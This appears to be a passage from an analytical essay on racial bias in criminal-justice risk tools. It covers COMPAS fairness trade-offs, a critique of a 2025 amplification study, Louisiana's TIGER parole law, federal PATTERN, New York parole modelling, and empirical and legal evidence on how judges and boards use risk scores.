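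Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result independently for scores that have not been cut into two classes, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Let y be the average score, expressed as a probability, among people who are rearrested and x the average among people who are not. Suppose x and y are each the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

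p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is 1 for group B and 2/3 for group A, but the left-hand side is the same for both, so the equation cannot hold for both groups. The only exception is when x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool predicts every case with certainty and is always right.

These proofs show that some gap in error rates was unavoidable in Broward County, but they do not fix its size. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a tool can equalise one of the two error rates and still have labels that mean the same thing in both groups. If COMPAS had missed 28% of rearrested white defendants, as it did for Black defendants, and its higher-risk labels had stayed as reliable as they were, the identity implies that the white false positive rate would have been 32%. The racial gap in false positive rates would then have been 13 points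 instead of 21. This calculation does not show whether any tool could achieve that with the information available. Chouldechova found unequal error rates in COMPAS across the whole range of cut-offs, so moving the cut-off for everybody would not have made the rates equal.

The result shows that a tool can have unequal false positive rates even if it scores equally risky people the same way, and that it can satisfy Northpointe's measure even if its mistakes affect one group more than another. Further analysis of the same tables cannot determine which measure to use, because that depends on which kind of error matters more and to whom.

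Rearrests may not be an accurate record of crime. Suppose Black and white defendants in Broward both reoffended at a rate of 51%, and police caught all the Black reoffenders but a random 77% of the white ones. That would reproduce ProPublica's rearrest rates. Among people with a higher-risk label, 77% of the white defendants would then have reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. The label would be roughly calibrated for rearrest but badly miscalibrated for crime. White offenders can also be more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, as the data on robbery and assault arrests in 16 states showed, and we can't tell from the Broward files which case applies.

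### Higher scores after adjustment

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai made the most direct attempt to measure amplification with these records in an article the *Indiana Law Journal* published in June 2025. The article circulated again in August 2026.

They first compared Black defendants with everyone else after adjusting for other characteristics, using weighting, matching and a machine-learning method called a causal forest. Weighting makes the groups comparable by counting some people more heavily, and matching by dropping people who have no close counterpart. The estimates ranged from 0.124 to 0.190, which they describe as risk scores 12% to 19% higher for Black people "with all things equal". They conclude that race causes the higher scores. Since their analysis divides the scores into high and low classes, the figures probably mean that Black defendants were 12 to 19 percentage points more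 likely to be in the high class.

The causal conclusion requires that the people compared are alike in every other respect that affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list do not include prior arrests or convictions. The list includes sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and the agency that did the scoring. It also includes the recommended level of supervision, which may itself depend on the scores. If it does, adjusting for it can hide part of a real difference or create a false one.

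Their 60,789 rows are also split almost equally among three COMPAS scales, for new crimes, violence and failure to appear in court, and some people appear in more than one row.

ProPublica adjusted for the number of prior offences, age, sex, the severity of the charge and later rearrest, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This is better evidence of an unexplained difference than a comparison of unadjusted scores, though age may account for some of it. ProPublica sorted people into only three age bands, which leaves age differences within each band unadjusted. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) shows that Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and that the chance of a new charge falls steadily with age.

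Other researchers disagree about whether the scores depend on race beyond its links with age and criminal history. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes one study that found no sign that they do, and reports racial effects in other studies and in its own analysis. All of these analyses lacked many of the answers that COMPAS uses. Because the formula does not include race, race can affect the scores only through those answers, and researchers who cannot see them cannot tell whether two defendants are alike. The adjusted gap is therefore a difference that the public data do not explain, and the evidence does not establish that it is an effect of race.

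The article's separate results for Hispanic defendants are unreliable because the group labeled "Hispanic" must include many people who are not Hispanic, most likely the Black defendants. In one test of 1,244 people, 731 (59%) appear as Hispanic. The test group seems to come from the same 6,216 people as Barenstein's corrected file, which contains 3,139 Black and 2,132 white defendants. Everyone else, including Hispanic defendants, makes up only 15% of that file.

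### The fall from 0.48 to 0.38

To test for amplification, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data and compared the racial disparity in its predictions with the disparity in the data. They used the disparate impact ratio, which equals 1 when the groups are treated equally. The ratio was 0.48 in the data and 0.38 in the predictions, and they conclude that the model made the disparity about a fifth worse.

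According to the appendix, the regression was trained to predict the COMPAS score, divided into two classes, rather than rearrest. (The appendix puts the cut at a score of 5, the main text at 6.) Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that this dataset cannot show who reoffended. The comparison therefore treats the outputs of a finished risk tool as the "data" and an imitation of that tool as the "model". The regression matched its target for 86% of people, whereas COMPAS predicts rearrest correctly for about 66%. A gap between the regression and the COMPAS scores is evidence about the effects of copying COMPAS, but it does not show that COMPAS exaggerated the differences in the arrest records on which Northpointe built it.

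#### What the ratio measures

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai define the ratio by favourable outcomes, which here would mean low-risk labels. But they explain it by saying that Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be classed as high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. Those numbers are about 1/0.48 and 1/0.38, so they fit a ratio that divides the other defendants' high-risk rate by the Black defendants' high-risk rate.

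Published counts support the second reading. In the article's later test, the standard model classed 218 of 621 Black defendants (35%) and 82 of 623 others (13%) as high risk. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.375, almost exactly the published figure. Dividing the low-risk rate for Black defendants by the rate for others gives 0.75.

The ratio of two groups' high-risk rates can grow while the gap between them shrinks. The article does not report the two rates behind the 0.48, but its other figures allow an estimate for the 1,244 people in the later test. One model labelled 14 of the 621 Black defendants high-risk, and its labels matched the COMPAS class for 52.5% of them, so COMPAS must have classed between 45% and 50% of them as high-risk. The same reasoning gives 20% to 23% for the other defendants. The gap was therefore 22 to 29 percentage points in the COMPAS classes and 22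 points in the standard model's predictions. The standard model labelled fewer people high-risk in both groups, but the proportional reduction was larger among the other defendants, so the ratio rose. By the directional measure, which counts percentage points, the standard model did not amplify the difference.

The claim that 79% of the final bias came from the data and 21% from the model contains a smaller error. The increase is 21% of the original disparity, but only 17% of the final disparity.

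#### How much a threshold would do

A threshold alone would produce much of the change in the ratio. Suppose 48% of Black defendants and 23% of others are in a high COMPAS class, and a model predicts that class with exactly correct probabilities and labels everyone above 50% as high-risk. If the two groups are equal in size and the evidence follows the bell curves used in the earlier threshold calculation, the results are as follows.

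| | High-risk, Black | High-risk, others | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS class | 48% | 23% | 2.1 |
| Model with 86% accuracy | 48% | 19% | 2.5 |
| Model with 80% accuracy | 47% | 16% | 3.0 |

The regression was 86% accurate in one of the article's tests and 79% accurate in another. Together, these cases cover the published rise from 2.07 to 2.66. The probabilities in the example contain no racial error, so the published rise is not evidence of such error.

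Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could check how much of the amplification comes from the threshold by publishing the average predicted probability for each group. If race was one of the inputs and the regression had no penalty on its weights, fitting it would make the average probability in each group equal the outcome's recorded share in that group's training data, and all the amplification would come from the threshold.

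#### From one regression to most models

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai expect most decision-making models to be more biased than their training data when the recorded outcome is biased. They reason that such a model maximises accuracy for the biased outcome and so picks up traits that correlate with being Black. This explains why a model would reproduce the bias in its labels, but not why it would exceed that bias.

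The evidence comes from one type of model and two datasets, COMPAS and a set of US mortgage applications from 2019. An earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and a co-author found that a model trained on lenders' decisions in the mortgage data worsened the disparity by 13%. Even within the COMPAS tests, the size of the effect depends on the set-up. In a second experiment, the starting model classed 48% of the same Black defendants and 22% of the same other defendants as high risk, a ratio of 2.2, which is only slightly above the 2.07 in the data.

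They also suggest that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much as their regression does, because models of this type perform better than COMPAS. But greater accuracy in predicting rearrest does not establish this. The study also does not support their further claim that minority groups would fare better without the tool, because they did not examine any decisions by judges.

### The cost of fairness constraints

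Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that making a tool satisfy the common definitions of fairness would in theory reduce public safety. Suppose a jail has one place and there are two defendants, one with a 60% chance of committing a crime if released and the other with a 40% chance. Holding the first prevents more crime on average. Requiring equal detention rates across races may force the court to hold the second instead, which adds 0.2 expected crimes. Applying one risk threshold to everybody prevents the most crime for a given number of places.

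On this view, applying a single threshold to everyone can produce a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. More of them have high scores, in part because more have prior arrests, which predict reoffending. Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues returned to the problems with error-rate comparisons in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Their argument also appeals to equal treatment, since under a single threshold two people with the same risk get the same decision whatever their race.

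Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the 60% and 40% are predicted chances of rearrest, not of committing a crime, and police do not arrest everyone at the same rate for the same conduct. If the forecasts overstate the danger from Black defendants, a constraint that lowers them could make decisions more accurate about crime while making them look less accurate about arrests. Citing work by Emily Black and colleagues, they add that several models usually predict about equally well, so a less discriminatory one may be available without losing accuracy.

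The reply is sound but incomplete. Blum and Stangl's theorem supports it under certain conditions, but the argument also needs evidence that Broward's arrest records are biased in the right direction and by about the right amount. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research on drug arrests, police stops and violent crime elsewhere, but they have no measure of offending for the people in their data.

#### What the constrained models did

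To test whether fairness constraints reduce accuracy, the researchers trained models under two of them, equalised odds and demographic parity (equal shares of each group classed as low risk), and compared the predictions with actual rearrests.

Their error counts are easy to misread because one part of the article defines a "positive" as a high-risk prediction, but in these tables it means low risk. The totals confirm this, since "positives" make up 58% of the Black defendants and 71% of the others, which matches the shares without a rearrest in Barenstein's corrected data. A "false positive" here is therefore a person whom the model rated low-risk but police rearrested. The next table gives the errors in plain terms for 621 Black defendants, 262 of whom police rearrested, and 623 others, 179 of whom they rearrested.

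| | Black, before | Black, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity** | | | | |
| Classed as high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| **Equalised odds** | | | | |
| Classed as high risk | 296 | 156 | 135 | 63 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 96 | 27 | 45 | 12 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 62 | 133 | 89 | 128 |

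The model with demographic parity achieved it by labeling almost everyone low-risk. It flagged only 23 of 1,244 people as high-risk and missed about 95% of those whom police rearrested. Its accuracy in predicting rearrest was 65.9%, down from 74.2% and close to the 64.5% that would result from labeling every defendant low-risk. A correction for the over-policing of Black defendants should mainly change the forecasts for Black defendants. This model is a poor example of a constraint repairing biased data because it also removed nearly all the high-risk labels from other defendants.

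Among Black defendants, the constraint produced 61 fewer wrong high-risk labels and 143 more low-risk labels for people whom police later rearrested. If, because of bias in the arrest records, 41 of those 143 rearrests (29%) did not reflect a crime that should count against release, the total number of errors would be the same with and without the constraint. This assumes that none of the 61 people who avoided a high-risk label committed a crime that police missed, and that both kinds of error are equally serious. A share that large is conceivable if many of the arrests were for minor drug offences, but the article does not break the rearrests down by offence.

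The equalised-odds results support Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument better than the results they emphasise. Across both groups, wrong high-risk labels fell by 102 and missed rearrests rose by 110. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.5% to 75.9%. Whether this is a worse outcome depends on how a court weighs detaining someone unnecessarily against a rearrest that detention might have prevented. However, the constraint did not equalise error rates for rearrest. The model missed 51% of rearrested Black defendants and 72% of other rearrested defendants, probably because it had learned to equalise errors in predicting the COMPAS class.

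These counts call for caution because both starting models predicted rearrest considerably better than COMPAS, at 74% and 77% compared with about 66%, even though they were trained to predict the COMPAS score. A model trained to reproduce a score would not normally outperform it by so much, and the article does not explain how these did. The inputs may have included information recorded after the scoring, which no court would have when deciding whom to release.

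## Parole and court risk tools in use, compared with decisions made by people

The COMPAS records include scores and later arrests, but not what judges would have decided without the scores. A tool's effect on prisoners also depends on how much freedom the law gives officials to depart from it. Louisiana law now gives the parole board almost no freedom to do so when a prisoner's score is too high.

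### Louisiana's TIGER score

TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. They used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people who had left the state's prisons, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). Keith Nordyke, one of the developers, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to use the ratings to give high-risk prisoners more counselling, therapy and job training.

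The inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Most describe events before the current prison term, and none records what a prisoner has done in prison to change. Nevada's parole sheet, by contrast, takes off a point for completing a programme.

LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. The university gives no figures by race, and a tool's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors differ by race. A tool could be right about 80% of prisoners in both the Black and white groups, while most of its mistakes overestimated risk for one group and underestimated it for the other.

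From 2018, the parole board used TIGER as one factor among many. For hearings from August 2024, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) allows parole only for prisoners with a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the corrections secretary. The law does not name TIGER, but that is the tool the state uses. Under the earlier rules, parole by majority vote required a low rating, but a unanimous panel could release someone with a moderate rating.

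A low rating is only one of the conditions for release. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the others, which include a unanimous vote, 36 months without a major disciplinary offence and, where the prison offers it, 100 hours of pre-release programming. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime after 1 August 2024, so the rating matters mainly to people already in prison by then.

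About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, are rated moderate or high risk, although some would not qualify for parole anyway. Hale would not get a parole hearing if Louisiana rated him a moderate risk, as Nevada might. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole.

#### The cases of Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

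Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges when he prepared for a parole hearing in September 2024. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes, signed up for drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that his moderate TIGER rating made him ineligible. Decades earlier he had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and TIGER gives considerable weight to past violations.

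Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. His prison warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica interviewed him almost four years later, he was working full-time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

These cases show that the law works as its text suggests. A moderate rating ended Alexander's application before any official considered his record in prison, whereas a board with more discretion had released a man with the same rating. The two cases cannot show that TIGER overestimates risk for Black prisoners or for anyone else. Even if the tool were perfectly calibrated and 40 of every 100 people with a moderate rating reoffended, Allen could be one of the 60 who did not. Journalists also choose cases that illustrate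 a problem, so these two cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued in the same article that the inputs would make the tool biased. She pointed to the racial gap in drug arrests and said that people from poor areas have fewer chances to build a work history. Her argument gives good reason to expect bias, but the amount depends on how TIGER weighs each answer and on whether the outcomes used to build it were also biased.

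To test whether TIGER amplifies bias, researchers would need the share of Black and white prisoners who receive each rating, and each group's reoffending rate in the data used to build TIGER. ProPublica reports that Black people make up nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's population, but that doesn't show how TIGER rates prisoners of each race. The Bureau of Justice Assistance funded a project that was to include an independent evaluation of TIGER's predictive validity. Such an evaluation could show whether TIGER amplifies bias if it reported results by race.

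#### Parole since the law changed

Between August and mid-December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. ProPublica and Verite News later compared the first two years in office of Governor Jeff Landry, who signed the law, with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
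| People paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

Releases fell by 673, both because the board held fewer hearings and because it granted parole less often. If the board had still paroled 48 people per 100 hearings, the smaller number of hearings would have produced about 343 releases. On this calculation, the drop in hearings accounts for 515 of the lost releases and the lower parole rate for 158. If the change in the parole rate is counted first instead, the drop in hearings accounts for 277 and the lower rate for 396.

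The score can explain only part of the drop in hearings. The new disciplinary condition also excludes people, and the law was in force for only part of Landry's first two years. The board's executive director also says that a 2017 reform had made many nonviolent prisoners eligible for parole, and that most of them had already left. Landry appointed five of the seven board members, which may explain why the board became less willing to release the people it saw. Without figures by race, it is impossible to tell from the totals whether the law widened the gap between Black and white prisoners.

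Under the law, board members can no longer offset a mistaken moderate rating, but a single member can still refuse parole to a low-risk prisoner. Any racial gap in the ratings therefore becomes a racial gap in eligibility, and the board's refusals can add to the disparity.

Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law may violate the US Constitution's ban on retroactively increasing a punishment, because people expected a chance of parole when judges sentenced them. No court is known to have ruled on that argument. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, expects the state's wider rollback of parole to double its prison population by 2034.

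### The federal PATTERN tool

Federal prisons use a tool that officials have tested much more openly. The First Step Act of 2018 led to PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which has separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed since November 1987, so PATTERN is not used to decide parole. However, prisoners can earn credits in prison programmes towards an earlier move to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release, and they normally need a minimum or low risk rating to use those credits.

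The Department of Justice reported in December 2021 that the general scales over-predicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, while the violent scales under-predicted violent reoffending by some minority groups. When a scale over-predicts for a group, its members reoffend less often than their scores imply. Some of them will miss the low rating and the earlier transfer even though they are no riskier than white prisoners who get them.

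The two errors work in opposite directions, so it is too simple to say that PATTERN is biased against minorities. Both errors are also measured against recorded outcomes, mainly new arrests. If police detect a larger share of the offences that Black people commit, as the evidence on drugs suggests, PATTERN overestimates their actual offending by more than the official figures show. For assaults and robberies, some records suggest lower arrest rates for Black offenders, so the overestimate could be smaller than the official figures show.

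The Department of Justice has since published a fourth review, which covers people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019. It tests predictive accuracy and racial and ethnic neutrality over one, two and three years. The earlier reviews covered releases from 2009 to 2018, so researchers can use the series to check whether an error persists in people whose data the developers had not seen.

*Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), the first external validation of the tool, found that it predicted both general and violent reoffending well, and that people could change their scores and risk levels while in custody. The fourth official review examines how much of this change comes simply from getting older. Alexander, by contrast, said officials had told him he could do nothing to change his TIGER score.

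Selective labels are also a smaller problem for PATTERN than for parole tools. Almost all federal prisoners eventually leave prison, whether or not an official considers them safe, so PATTERN's data is missing far fewer outcomes.

### Michigan's classification pilot

On 1 December 2026, Michigan began testing a new tool in selected men's prisons. The state developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation. The tool sets a prisoner's security level and does not decide release. The level determines how freely a prisoner can move, how closely staff supervise him and which activities he can join, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, a local radio report that includes the corrections department's announcement. Michigan has four levels for its general prison population, numbered I, II, IV and V.

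The department expects the tool to predict future violence about 30% more accurately. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) instead gives the goal as a 30% reduction in the risk of violence. These claims differ because better predictions reduce violence only if staff can use them to prevent it. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated the 30%, what information the tool uses, whether staff can override it or how the department will detect bias. The announcement also does not describe the tool as artificial intelligence.

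A prisoner's security level can still affect parole indirectly. Under the Michigan Administrative Code's *Section R. 791.4401*, classification reflects the confinement a prisoner needs and is not a punishment. But people at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education, which could help at a parole hearing. Nevada's parole sheet counts custody level directly.

Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told the Daily Press about a man who did not receive parole because Michigan had classified him as a gang member. After a reassessment found that he had left the gang years earlier, he was able to join a programme and go free. The case shows how a mistaken prison classification can affect release even when classification and parole are formally separate, but it happened under the existing rules and so is not evidence about the new tool.

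### New York's parole board compared with a model

None of these three cases shows whether a model would treat prisoners more evenly than a parole board. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) made that comparison for New York. They asked whom the state's board could have released between 2012 and 2015 if it had considered only the risk of a new arrest. They used a model to evaluate the board and took no position on whether the board should adopt it.

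The board released just under 20% of applicants. White men made up 37.4% of those released and 31.5% of those refused, while Black men made up 42.8% of those released and 48.1% of those refused. Combined with the totals, these shares give release rates of about 22% for white men, 19% for Hispanic men and 18% for Black men. The rates are per decision, so a man refused twice counts twice.

#### How the model predicted risk

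Laqueur and Copus trained their model on 4,168 men who had left prison on parole. It used 91 items, including age, race, prison, time served and arrest history, to predict any arrest, and any violent felony arrest, within three years.

They used a method called Super Learner, which combines several models. Here there were four: the average arrest rate, a random forest and a second method that both combine many decision trees, and a regression that drops weak predictors. The procedure splits the men into ten groups, trains each model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. It then finds the weights that make the combined forecasts closest to what happened:

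forecast = w₁ × average + w₂ × forest + w₃ × trees + w₄ × regression

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Laqueur and Copus also made the forecast for each released man with a model that had not used his outcome.

When one man was later arrested and another was not, the model had forecast a higher risk for the arrested man 79% of the time. For violent felony arrests, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were similar for men the board released and men it refused, so its decisions were only weakly related to the risk the model predicted.

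#### Checking the men whom the board refused

Because of selective labels, the model could underestimate the risk of men whom the board denied parole for reasons missing from the records. Laqueur and Copus tested for this in three ways.

The most useful test covered 6,784 men whom the board had denied parole but who left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well. It predicted that 9% would be arrested for violent felonies, but 11.7% were, 30% more than predicted. Typically, only about nine months passed between the last hearing and release, so the men are unlikely to have become much safer in the meantime.

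The second test used releases from 2017, when the board's release rate rose to 31% after public criticism and the appointment of new commissioners. The model predicted that 15% of the 1,998 men released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the whole difference came from the extra men whom the earlier board would have refused, about 35% of those released, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted. The model's 3% forecast for violent felonies matched the outcome.

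The last test used 3,642 men who had a second hearing. Laqueur and Copus estimated from the records alone that these men had a 20% chance of release at their first hearing. The board released 24% of them at the second. If hidden information had made these men much less suitable for release than their files suggested, the second figure should have been lower.

These tests found underestimates of up to about 50%. To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus also calculated what would happen if the refused men were twice as likely to be arrested as the model predicted.

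| | Board's record, 2015 | If the forecasts are right | If refused men's risk is twice the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest release rate without raising either arrest rate | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The claim that the board could have more than doubled releases comes from the first row. In the other two rows, the board releases as many men as before but chooses those with the lowest predicted risk of violence.

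#### What "without raising the arrest rate" means

The arrest rate is the share of released men who are arrested, so releasing more men at the same rate means more arrests. If 1,000 men apply and the board releases 200, an arrest rate of 33% means 66 men are arrested within three years. If it releases 490 at the same rate, about 162 are arrested. Many of the extra 290 men would have left prison later anyway, so some of these arrests would happen sooner rather than add to the total. But the study does not show that New York could have doubled releases without more crime in those years. The calculation that keeps releases at 200 implies fewer arrests, 34 instead of 66, even if the refused men were twice as risky as predicted.

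The model's precision also accounts for less of the large possible increase in releases than it may seem to. Laqueur and Copus estimate that if the board had released everyone, 35% would have been arrested within three years and 8% arrested for a violent felony. Among the men it released from 2012 to 2015, the average rates were 31% and 6.9%. The board had therefore selected a group only slightly less likely to be arrested than the applicants as a whole.

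#### How the racial disparity disappeared

Laqueur and Copus report that the board could have released equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white men and still come within 1% of the increase in releases possible without that requirement. Equal release rates were an added condition, which ranking people by risk would not necessarily have met. The small effect of this condition is plausible because the original gap was only about 4 percentage points and every group included many low-risk men.

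The model is less biased than the board on this measure, but only when someone sets it to equalise release rates, which the board could also have done. The estimates barely changed when Laqueur and Copus removed race from the model, so the result does not depend on using race to predict risk.

#### Assumptions behind the estimate

The comparison treats risk as all that matters, but New York law also lets the board consider the seriousness of the crime. About 1% of men released after serving time for second-degree murder were arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% for third-degree burglary. Basing release only on predicted risk would therefore free more of the murderers and fewer of the burglars. Someone who believes murder deserves longer punishment would not see the board's refusals as mistakes. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge they cannot tell whether the board judged risk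 badly or cared more about retribution and public reaction.

The main test also leaves out an important group, men serving life sentences whom the board kept refusing. Life sentences have no expiry date, so these men cannot be among the 6,784. The low arrest rate among released murderers is based on the few whom the board trusted enough to release. The 2017 releases may have included more of the men it had kept refusing, but the follow-up lasted only a year.

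If the board held Black applicants to a stricter standard, bias reversal is also possible. To rule it out, the forecasts would have to be accurate for refused men in each racial group, not only on average.

Laqueur and Copus emphasise violent felonies because they expect arrests for them to show less racial bias than drug arrests. The arrest data from 16 states cast doubt on this expectation for robbery and assault.

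These objections mostly reduce confidence in the exact figures of 49% and 80%. They don't make the board's decisions look closely related to risk. The board released more than 40% of applicants in 2018, which also suggests that there was room for change. Laqueur and Copus estimate that even then it could have released almost 50% more men without raising the predicted arrest rates, assuming that refused men were twice as risky as forecast.

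### What officials do with a score

New York's parole board already had risk scores in these years, having adopted COMPAS after a 2011 law required it to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. Yet most of the prisoners in 168 transcripts of parole refusals had low-risk scores, according to a 2021 Vera Institute of Justice report that Laqueur and Copus cite. A calculation that assumes officials follow a model perfectly may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when they are only given its output.

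A hypothetical court shows why researchers need to separate the score from officials' departures from it.

| Detained per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decides without a score | 35 | 55 | 20 points |
| Judge follows the score every time | 30 | 45 | 15 points |
| Judge sees the score but may depart from it | 28 | 53 | 25 points |

Introducing the score widened the gap by 5 points. The gap would have narrowed by 5 points if the judge had followed the score, so the judge's departures from it account for the increase. A study that compared only the first and last rows might wrongly attribute the increase to the formula.

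#### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for trends that differed by region.

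Accounting for county matters because judges in different counties responded differently. If judges in mostly white counties become more lenient and judges elsewhere do not, the statewide racial gap grows even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

Alex Albright found such a pattern in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), a study of the same law. She also found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation of leniency for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, a difference that geography could not explain. Both groups had the same score, so this part of the gap came from the judges' decisions. It is harder to say whether the judges were prejudiced, since they may have seen relevant details missing from the data.

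Virginia gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Racial disparities did not change detectably across the state, but they grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most. The last finding is less certain because courts chose how much to rely on the scores, and those that relied on them most may have differed in other ways.

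Judges in Virginia often departed from the scores to show leniency to young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges commonly treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence. A departure from the score can therefore reflect a judge's view of what a sentence is for, rather than a failure to predict risk. The same may be true in New York.

#### Pennsylvania's parole board

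Richard Berk's *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (2017) examines Pennsylvania's parole board, which received machine-learning forecasts for some cases but not others, in a way that closely resembled random assignment. Each forecast classified a person as likely to be arrested for a violent crime, likely to be arrested only for a nonviolent one, or unlikely to be arrested at all.

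The forecasts did not noticeably change how many people the board released, but they appeared to change whom it released. On balance, the evidence suggested that rearrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes. This is the most direct evidence that a score can help a parole board, and it is more encouraging than the results from Kentucky and Virginia. But Berk's main results cover releases and rearrests, so they do not show whether the forecasts narrowed racial disparities.

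#### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see a defendant's score from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2023). Random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike on average, even in details nobody recorded. Providing the score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. It did not detectably change existing racial differences, but it appeared to increase a difference between men and women.

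The null result from one county makes it unlikely that showing this score in this court has a large effect. There could still be a modest change in either direction, especially within a single racial group.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial to compare the judge with the tool itself. The tool's recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The tool also tended to recommend unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white defendants. In this court, the tool looked more biased than the judge, although showing its recommendations to the judge left the racial gap about the same.

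The New York and Dane County studies together rule out a general answer to whether tools are more or less biased than people. In New York, a model could have released equal shares of each group with little loss because the board gave little weight to risk. In Dane County, a different tool performed worse than a judge. The Kentucky and Virginia studies show that a change in disparity can depend more on which officials use a score, and for whom they override it, than on the formula.

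### Legal duties that bear on skewed data

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a judge's use of COMPAS at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker kept the formula secret and he could not check how it had produced his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing but said that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

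The court also required pre-sentence reports that contain a COMPAS score to include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warnings must also cover the tool's use of a national comparison sample and the lack, at the time, of a completed validation study for Wisconsin. These last two points concern sampling bias, because a national sample may not represent the people Wisconsin courts sentence.

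These warnings do not require anyone to correct the data or the scores, and a judge who reads that a tool may overestimate risk still does not know by how much. The ruling also covers only sentencing in Wisconsin, so *Loomis* does not bind Louisiana. Under Louisiana's parole law, a moderate rating is enough to prevent release, which goes well beyond the advisory role that the Wisconsin court accepted.

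The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the data that AI systems use. It bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Other systems that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal sentences, so a machine-learning parole tool would probably fall into this category. A points-based checklist that officials wrote by hand might not count as AI.

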